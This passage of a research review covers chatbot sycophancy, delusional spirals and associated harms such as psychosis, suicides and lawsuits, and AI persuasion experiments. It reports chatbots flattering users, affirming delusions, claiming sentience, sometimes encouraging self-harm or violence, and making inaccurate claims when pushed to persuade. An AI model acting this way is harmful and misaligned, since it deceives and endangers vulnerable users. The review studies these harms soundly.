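When the loop is below a critical strength, a user with no initial bias returns to doubt, but above it doubt becomes unstable and the user settles into one of two firm convictions. Strong, genuine evidence can push the user out of a false conviction. But in this model the chatbot retrieves the evidence, and if it chooses only sources that suit the user, the evidence strengthens the loop. Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing a chatbot by opening several separate conversations, each leaning slightly in a different direction,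 and checking whether its evidence changes to match. Neither their model nor that of Chandra's team has been fitted to data from real users.

Friends who disagree also provide outside evidence, if the user still confides in them. The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* gives some reason to doubt that users keep doing so.

Konigsberg gave the simulated user a friend who only listens. After the user had spent 50 rounds with an always sycophantic chatbot, the friend heard ten reports from the user and ended up 11.4 percentage points less confident in the truth than if the chatbot had been impartial. Informed users were hardly ever deluded themselves, but they still passed on 85 to 95% of this effect. Konigsberg calls this contagion and concludes that protecting individual users doesn't protect the people around them.

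That conclusion is too strong. An informed user facing constant flattery learns nothing and stays near 50%, so their friend learns nothing either. The gap arises because friends of people with an impartial chatbot hear some of the truth. This loss matters, but the friend is left ignorant rather than deluded. Friends of naive users who became deluded, however, do absorb some of the false belief. The simulation can't show whether a friend who argued back would stop the spiral, because the friend never tells the user anything that changes the user's mind.

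Simulated users also can't leave the conversation. In the model, someone who stops after ten replies can't pass 99% confidence in the false belief, so being able to leave should prevent many spirals. But it could also make long conversations more dangerous. If people tend to leave when a chatbot contradicts them, those still talking after a hundred messages will mostly be the ones it has agreed with.

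### Experiments with people

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people, using a classic puzzle about a hidden rule. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences, and they guessed again after each. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something more specific, such as numbers that increase by two. If the chatbot then shows them 8, 10, 12, this seems to confirm their guess without telling them anything new.

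| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chatbot's ordinary behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Participants did no worse with a fifth version, which was told to praise them enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule. This fits the idea that the choice of evidence does more harm than the praise. But the ordinary chatbot's choice of examples may not have come from a tendency to please users. Language models learn to continue patterns, and 8, 10, 12 is an obvious continuation of 2, 4, 6.

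The task was also unimportant to the participants, who typically finished in under six minutes. More of those who saw random numbers left before giving a final rating, which makes the comparison of confidence less reliable. Even so, the experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot can make people surer of a wrong answer without telling them anything false.

The main evidence against the model is Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that sycophantic advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The advice was about as slanted (62% of considerations) as a truthful sycophant's can be in favour of the false answer (64% of reports). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. In their own mathematical account, sycophancy does harm only when users don't expect it or when it exceeds what they are used to. People who used AI at least weekly moved further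 from their initial leaning than less frequent users, which fits this explanation, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

The facts and objections in the advice probably helped too. In the model every report carries the same weight, but in the experiment the advice moved people further from their leanings when it contained more facts and objections. Participants in the number puzzle had no such help, because they could check their guess only against the chatbot's examples. This suggests that sycophancy is most likely to strengthen beliefs that users can't easily test for themselves.

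Both experiments were too short to produce a spiral like those in the simulations, which takes at least twelve chatbot replies. The puzzle had three rounds, and Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations lasted about three minutes, with four or five replies from the chatbot.

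## Delusions, self-harm and deaths linked to chatbots

Nobody could ethically run an experiment to test whether a chatbot can drive someone into a severe delusion. Evidence on the worst outcomes therefore comes from people who have already been harmed, from psychiatric records and from companies' counts of worrying conversations.

### Chat logs from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 chatbot users who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. Many came to the study through a support group, and some had told their stories to journalists. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers had a language model check every message for 28 features, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts. On a test sample, the model agreed with the majority view of human readers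 77.9% of the time, so the percentages below are approximate.

In their introduction, the researchers say more than 80% of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, but a chart caption gives the figure as more than 70%. Both figures probably overstate flattery in the everyday sense, because one of the six sycophancy codes was for summarising what the user had just said, which good counsellors also do. That code applied to 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. More worryingly, the chatbots told users in 37.5% of messages that they or their ideas had grand significance. In 21.2%, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or was conscious. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. About half of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel.

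When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. After a user declared love, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within its next few messages. Affection may have kept people talking, but people already absorbed in a long conversation may also have become more affectionate, and the logs aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

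Two of the researchers read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings after 66.2% of these and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56.4%. It encouraged or assisted self-harm after 9.9%, or about seven messages. One of the 19 users died by suicide during a conversation with a chatbot.

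The researchers also confirmed 82 messages about violence towards others. Their chart shows the chatbot encouraging the user in a third of these cases, but their text says 17%. The 17% may be a mistake, since it matches the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence (16.7%).

Because Moore and colleagues selected people who had come to harm, their sample cannot show how common such conversations are. They also left out logs with no sign of delusions, which is why all 19 contained them. They had no logs from heavy users who stayed well. If GPT-4o flattered those people just as often, flattery alone can't explain who became deluded. But the logs do show that chatbots repeatedly affirmed delusions in real conversations, as they do in the mathematical models of delusional spirals, and that safeguards sometimes failed in a crisis.

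*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers more people in less detail. It describes 185 survey reports of mental health harm, of which 102 clearly involved delusions. More than half of these delusions were grandiose and about a third were persecutory. In 50 of the 102 reports, the chatbot had validated the belief. Only 32.4% of all 185 reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, and 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions, hallucinations or disordered thought. Earlier illness may be more common among those affected than these figures suggest, because many respondents left out details (only 64 reports included how long the person had used chatbots) and people with no other explanation for an illness may be the most likely to report a chatbot.

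### Psychiatric records

In Denmark, Olsen and two colleagues searched psychiatric patients' clinical notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", along with common misspellings. The notes covered 53,974 patients. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of the 38, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six and eating disorders for five. The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

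Those 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total, but the rate at which chatbots harm psychiatric patients could be higher or lower. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so they will have missed cases. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the research, calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg". But some of these patients might have deteriorated without a chatbot. It's impossible to tell from the notes, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that chatbots caused the harm.

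A study at an American hospital found a lower rate. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that Zachary Bergson and colleagues studied 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026, and linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 of them (0.013%, or about one in 7,700). The Danish figure for delusions alone is 0.020%, which is fairly close, given that the studies took place in different countries and relied on what clinicians happened to write down.

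Bergson's team looked at a second group of 28 patients, whose delusions involved AI but whose notes contained no evidence that they had used AI. Among the patients whose psychosis the researchers linked to chatbot use, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of the second group. Because the groups were so small, the true gap could be anything from under 10 to more than 50 percentage points. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks that people in early psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Age is another possible explanation, since first episodes tend to occur in young adults, who also use chatbots more.

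The researchers point out that 24 of the 28 cases appeared after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits that model's reputation for sycophancy. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had heard more about the problem. According to *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study, the search term "ChatGPT" matched only 53.6% of the cases, so it is unclear how many of these patients had used GPT-4o.

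The Vanderbilt study compares groups of patients who were already psychotic, so it can't show whether chatbots make psychosis more likely. To test that, researchers would need to compare how much people used chatbots before they developed psychosis with how much similar people who stayed well used them.

Clinicians' impressions differ too. The Vanderbilt team began its search after noticing more patients with delusions about AI. Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, expected a large increase in such patients after reading the news, but the increase never came. If only one patient in several thousand is affected, many clinics will rarely see a case and a few will see several.

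### How common the warning signs are among users

Hospital records miss people who never seek treatment. Companies can look for warning signs in users' conversations, but they can't examine the users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% might be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group.

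ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so the first rate corresponds to:

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

This number is very uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system produces false alarms. If the system wrongly flags just one unaffected user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the people counted are false alarms and only 160,000 show real signs. If it raises no false alarms but misses half of the people it should find, the true number is 1.12 million. OpenAI published neither error rate. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give an annual total, because many of the same people probably appear week after week.

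The figure of 560,000 is better evidence of how many vulnerable people a chatbot may be talking to than of how many ChatGPT has harmed. People with psychosis use popular products like everyone else, so even an exact count would include some who would have been ill anyway.

Anthropic's research measures something broader than mental illness. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for signs that a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own or with actions that went against their values. They call the first of these reality distortion potential, and rate it from none to severe:

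- **Mild:** the chatbot is sycophantic or leaves a small factual error uncorrected.
- **Moderate:** it validates a questionable belief, fails to challenge a misperception or gives biased information.
- **Severe:** it confirms a delusional belief, such as a government plot against the user, or provides fabricated information.

About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) were rated severe. Some of these may have involved fabricated information without any delusion. Across moderate and severe cases, Sharma and colleagues found that sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism and outright fabrication was rare. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. A chatbot that assures someone that their ex-husband is secretly jealous may be distorting reality, but few psychiatrists would call the user psychotic. Other conversations were much closer to the logs that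 Moore and colleagues collected. In one group, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" to validate users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

In 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. The interval covers sampling error but not mistakes by the classifier. The true rate may be higher, since the researchers couldn't see what people did after the chat. They searched for these signs in moderate as well as severe cases, so the figures don't mean that nearly two thirds of severe conversations left someone with a false belief.

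For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. Fewer people than that would be involved, because some would have several of these conversations. The estimate also assumes that people use other chatbots in similar ways to Claude, where about 40% of conversations were about software development. The rates of about 0.07% from Denmark, OpenAI and Anthropic don't confirm one another, because they are shares of psychiatric patients, weekly users and conversations respectively.

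### Sewell Setzer III, Adam Raine and other cases

Two deaths have shaped public debate more than any of these rates. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024 after talking intensively with a chatbot on Character.AI. Later that year, his mother sued the company in Florida and called its product addictive and manipulative. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) describes his final exchange, in which the chatbot told him to "please come home". Those words don't mention suicide, so their significance depends on the earlier messages between him and the chatbot.

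In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed a wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach" over thousands of pages of conversations. Seven more lawsuits filed against OpenAI that November alleged harms including delusions, dependency and suicide.

Nobody disputes that both boys died or that they had used chatbots heavily. Their families allege in lawsuits that the chatbots contributed to their deaths and that the companies are legally responsible. Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, and whether it missed a clear warning or gave a dangerous answer, but not whether a boy would have lived if it had answered differently. A court may still have to decide this, but only on the balance of probabilities, and a settlement would leave the question open. The discussion of the law on companions covers how courts have dealt with such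 claims.

Both companies later changed their products. OpenAI described plans to direct users to crisis services and to have people review conversations that suggested a risk of physical harm. Character.AI said it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. These changes show that the companies saw room for improvement, but making them is not the same as admitting that the chatbots caused the deaths.

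Nielsen and Osler also describe two cases of violence in which delusions are more prominent. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. According to news reports, ChatGPT had repeatedly affirmed his belief that she was poisoning him. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after his Replika "girlfriend" called his plan "very wise". Chail's case reached a criminal court, but evidence that the chatbot encouraged him does not show whether he would have made the attempt without it.

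### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists often call all these cases "AI psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, notes that this is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence so far can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) prefers "AI-associated psychosis", which describes a connection without asserting a cause. Most reported patients have delusions but not hallucinations or disordered thought, so some researchers, including Moore and colleagues, refer only to delusions.

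Nielsen and Osler object that the popular term "AI psychosis" covers too much. People have applied it to patients whose existing illness got worse, to people who fell ill for the first time and to people who fell in love with a chatbot. One published definition includes the worsening of any psychiatric symptom. Under it, someone whose anxiety and insomnia increased after long conversations with ChatGPT would have AI psychosis, even if they knew they were anxious. Lists of AI psychosis cases also include the deaths of Setzer and Raine, although the accounts of both centre on suicide rather than delusions.

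They also argue that what a delusion is about reveals little about the illness causing it. Someone convinced that the neighbours are spying on them may have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and each may need different treatment. New technology has long appeared in delusions. Moore and colleagues mention a classic work of 1919 that described patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them.

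This is a convincing argument against a new diagnosis, but it doesn't show that chatbots are just another subject for delusions. Unlike the influencing machine, a chatbot can write back, agree with the patient and add details. Nielsen and Osler accept that this relationship may be new. They suggest that a sycophantic chatbot can cause "existential drift", in which a person retreats into a private reality while still feeling that they share one with someone. Researchers have yet to test this philosophical proposal, which would also apply to some people who never become psychotic.

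The dispute about cause matters more for patients than the name does. A chatbot might cause an illness that would not otherwise have occurred, trigger an episode in someone already vulnerable, or make existing symptoms worse. The illness might also have developed anyway, with AI only supplying the subject of the delusions. The Vanderbilt researchers tried to sort their 28 cases this way. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64%, was the object of the delusions in 21%, and had rarely set off new symptoms. They based these judgements on clinical notes and used a rating system that has not been clinically validated.

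Individual case reports provide the best evidence that a chatbot can do more than amplify existing mental illness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and then for advice on self-development. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. Over eight weeks he became severely manic and came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them before entering a psychiatric ward. Seven months after his discharge he had no symptoms and was working full time.

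*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports another new case, in a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania. Other factors are sometimes clearly involved. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians thought the chatbot had affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment, but did not consider it the primary cause of the psychosis.

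Østergaard concludes that his case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case does make this more plausible, because the man had no known history and his delusions grew alongside his use of ChatGPT. But everyone who becomes manic has a first episode, often in early adulthood. Mania also makes people sleep less and talk more, so the man's intense use could have been an early symptom as well as a contributing cause. The evidence that chatbots reinforce delusions that have already begun is much stronger than the evidence that they make people ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

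An acutely ill patient may benefit from using a chatbot less, whether it started their delusion or only strengthened it. The clinicians in the substance-related case suggest that patients and services consider agreeing on a plan to restrict chatbot access during acute psychosis.

### Chatbots that help people in distress

Some people in distress benefit from chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, in American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Users' symptoms fell significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list. The trial is better evidence of an effect than any of the case reports of harm. However, people on a waiting list get neither attention nor any reason to expect improvement, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the therapy itself. It also provides little evidence about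 general assistants or people with psychosis.

In another study cited by Moore and colleagues, ordinary readers struggled to tell chatbots' replies from therapists' and rated the chatbots' as more empathetic. However, a reply can sound empathetic without helping the patient recover. Østergaard is unimpressed by the trials so far and wants researchers to test chatbot therapy as rigorously as other treatments. He advises caution for people with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

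General assistants have improved at handling crises, at least in their developers' tests. OpenAI had mental health professionals compare its models' replies to difficult conversations. It reports that a GPT-5 model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o on psychosis, mania and similar problems, and 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide, though the experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. An independent study, JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, reports that all three versions of ChatGPT tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies, though GPT-5 did better than the free product. Both results can be true, because a large relative improvement can still leave many bad replies.

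Tests of single replies may also miss the main danger, because a chatbot could pass on every message and still strengthen a delusion over a month. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* accepts that many benefits are real but argues that a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. OpenAI has started testing long conversations too, and estimates that its models are more than 95% reliable in conversations it chose for their difficulty. If that means one failure in 20 conversations, someone who had such a conversation every night could expect a failure about every three weeks.

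## How well AI persuades, and how much knowing the person adds

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot trying to change someone's mind can fit its arguments to a profile of the person and answer objections as they come up. Its developers can also train it to prefer replies that change minds. In experiments on political opinions, conversation and training have mattered much more than the profile, although public concern has focused on the profile. Chatbots in these experiments seem to persuade mainly by making many factual claims, some of them false.

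### What conversation, training and a profile each add

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested these factors on 76,977 UK adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The chatbots shifted opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven exchanges, or nine minutes.

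The table shows how many points each change added to the effect.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | +2.9 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | +3.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Reward model choosing each reply (Llama models) | +2.3 |
| Reward model choosing each reply (commercial models) | +0.6 |
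| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | +1.6 |
| Personalisation | +0.4 |

The researchers built the reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, it chose whichever of the chatbot's 12 or more drafts it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9. The paper's headline gain of up to 51% from post-training (training done after a model has learned to continue text) appears to come from this result. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

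The 51% figure is therefore a best case, but it is still worrying. The improved Llama model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and people can run models of this kind on their own computers, where no company's safeguards apply. The two versions of GPT-4o also differed by 3.5 points, although they were thought to be the same size. Ordinary updates to a commercial chatbot can evidently change how persuasive it is, whether or not anyone intends them to.

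The other headline figure, a 27% gain from prompting, comes from telling the chatbot to rely on facts and evidence. This produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that political campaigners favour did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (getting people to talk about their own experiences).

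Prompting may not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same fact-based instructions to newer chatbots and measured how many more people ended up on the chatbot's side. With the instructions, the figure fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4, from 18.5 to 19.2.

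Hackenburg and colleagues tried personalisation in three ways. They gave the chatbot the person's initial rating and written reasons, trained models on data that included nine demographic and political facts about each person, and built a reward model that used all this information. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average conversation's effect, and no method added more than 1 point.

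However, the comparison chatbot could also learn about the person as they talked. Someone who argues about immigration for nine minutes is likely to reveal what worries them about it, and any competent chatbot will respond to that. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to what the chatbot learns from the conversation. This could be one reason the profile adds so little compared with the conversation.

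### More claims and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims that the chatbots made, using a language model whose ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings. Across persuasion strategies, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

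Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one of the experiments, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. The reward model also made the Llama models' claims less accurate, but only by 2.2 percentage points.

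The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, compared with an average of fewer than six, and about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

False claims don't seem to make these chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to provide information. That test was weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across their experiments, the researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded better once they accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, a model pushed to produce more evidence gets more of it wrong. If so, a company could insist on accuracy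 without making its chatbot much less persuasive.

### A contest with debaters and canvassers

These experiments compared chatbots with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest between AI and skilled human persuaders, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. The software matched each person with an AI or a human persuader and did not reveal which.

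The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the policy issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The next table shows how far each human group moved opinion, in points out of 100, and how much further AI moved it.

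| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers also estimated a separate effect for everyone who had acted as a persuader, including the debaters, and the largest was still 4 points smaller than AI's.

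The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To find out whether this explained its lead, the researchers invited the debaters back. The 43 who returned spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them see the AI's instructions, their own results and what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made more factual claims but became only 1 point more persuasive, a change that could be due to chance. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

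When the AI had to write messages of about 50 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. This is strong evidence that the AI won because it could say more, and it may argue no better than a well-prepared champion when both write the same amount.

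The limits don't make AI any less persuasive outside the experiment, where nobody has to slow it down. But human persuaders outside the experiment can also copy and paste, and type while they wait for an answer, both of which the researchers prevented. A campaign volunteer with a file of prepared paragraphs might close some of the gap with AI.

It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. The claims may add up, or a larger number may be more likely to include one that matters to the listener. People may also take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one, which would be closer to exploiting a weakness than to open persuasion. Listeners were poor at judging accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of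 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

In the final experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

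The AI was therefore more than three times as effective, though the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The result matters because it shows what people did with real money, not just what they said they believed. But the sums were tiny, and someone who gives away 50 pence of a study payment might still refuse to sign up for a monthly donation. The canvassers also could not be seen or heard.

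### An earlier review that found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that AI and people were about equally persuasive. This systematic review, published in December 2025 before the results of the contest, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so any average advantage for AI seems to be small.

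Much of the disagreement comes from what the older studies tested. The review covered research available by May 2025, and five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven compared single written messages. A person writing one message can take as long as they like, and the reader sees texts of similar length, so AI gains nothing from being fast. The review's average is therefore close to what the contest found when the AI had to write at a human pace.

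Results also varied widely around this average, and about three quarters of the variation between studies was not due to chance. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the model, topic and format together, AI did about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. They warn against relying on this result, because 12 comparisons are too few to separate so many influences.

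Newer models may also be more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le had previously worked on research that found no clear difference between AI and real campaign advertisements. With models from 2025, conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate at state colleges by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. Some of that advantage probably comes from the extra time people spent on the subject, since the video lasted no more than a minute and the typical conversation had seven turns.

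### Messages written for a profile

Microtargeting became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used the Facebook data of about 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 American presidential election. It can only work if people respond differently to the same message, and political scientists have often found little or no difference. Language models revived concern about microtargeting because they can write a separate message for every voter at almost no cost.

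Early results seemed to show that tailoring a message to a person makes it more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported four sets of experiments with 1,788 people, in which messages that ChatGPT matched to someone's psychological profile had more influence than generic ones. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), people rated real political advertisements from Facebook as more persuasive when the text suited their openness to new experiences.

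A message that people rate as persuasive doesn't necessarily persuade them. For this reason, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which concerns chatbots that adapt to physiological signals, treats perceived persuasiveness and actual persuasion as separate outcomes.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured changes in opinion directly. GPT-4 wrote each participant a message on one of four political issues, using between one and nine facts about them, such as age, religion and party. These messages moved opinion by 4.8 points on average. Messages written without any personal information moved it by 6.2 points, and messages fitted to the wrong profile moved it by 3.1. The overall difference between correctly targeted and untargeted messages could be due to chance, but on two of the issues, sanctions on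 China and support for NATO, the targeted messages did clearly worse than the untargeted ones. Using more facts about a person didn't make the messages more persuasive.

One possible reason is that GPT-4 relied on stereotypes. A model told only that a reader is a 60-year-old Democrat may write for the typical older Democrat, and that message may not suit this reader. Telling voters what people like them supposedly care about can also put them off. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals in which messages fitted to the wrong person consistently raised less than generic ones. Correctly fitted messages raised more than generic ones in only one of the two studies.

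The best-known result in favour of targeting comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents were given six facts about the participant, including education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who didn't have them. That figure combines the effect of the facts with the effect of replacing a human opponent with GPT-4. News that the machine was 81% more persuasive "with personalisation" made it easy to credit the facts for the whole gain.

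Comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile isolates the profile's effect. The original paper reported that this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but in September 2026 the researchers corrected a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*). After the correction, the profile raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase and a p-value of 0.07. The experiment was too small to show whether the profile helped, and its result is compatible with no benefit or a large one.

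The debate format might also have made a profile more useful than in other settings. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not overwhelm people with evidence. When a persuader has room for only one argument, the choice of argument matters more. Human opponents given the same facts about the participant were no more persuasive than those without them.

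In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report two experiments, one on immigration and one on schools, each with about 1,800 Americans. GPT-4 argued against people's existing views using a generic message, a microtargeted message, a direct argument over six turns or a "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change. Most of these moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. The microtargeted message did no better than the generic one, though the experiments could have detected a difference of about 1.5 to 2 points.

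Conversation did not help in these experiments either. This conflicts with the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a message. Argyle and colleagues deliberately limited the whole encounter to a few minutes at most, and their motivational interviewer, which usually did worst, offered no new information. Both facts fit the idea that conversation works largely because it gives a chatbot time to make more claims.

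Tests outside political surveys have not shown that targeting helps either. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) used three language models to adapt advertisements to four demographic groups, then ran them on Meta's platforms. The adapted versions didn't significantly increase engagement, and some reduced it in particular groups. Survey ratings of an advertisement's appeal were also a poor guide to what users did when they saw it. Engagement does not measure persuasion directly, but an advertisement is unlikely to persuade people who ignore it.

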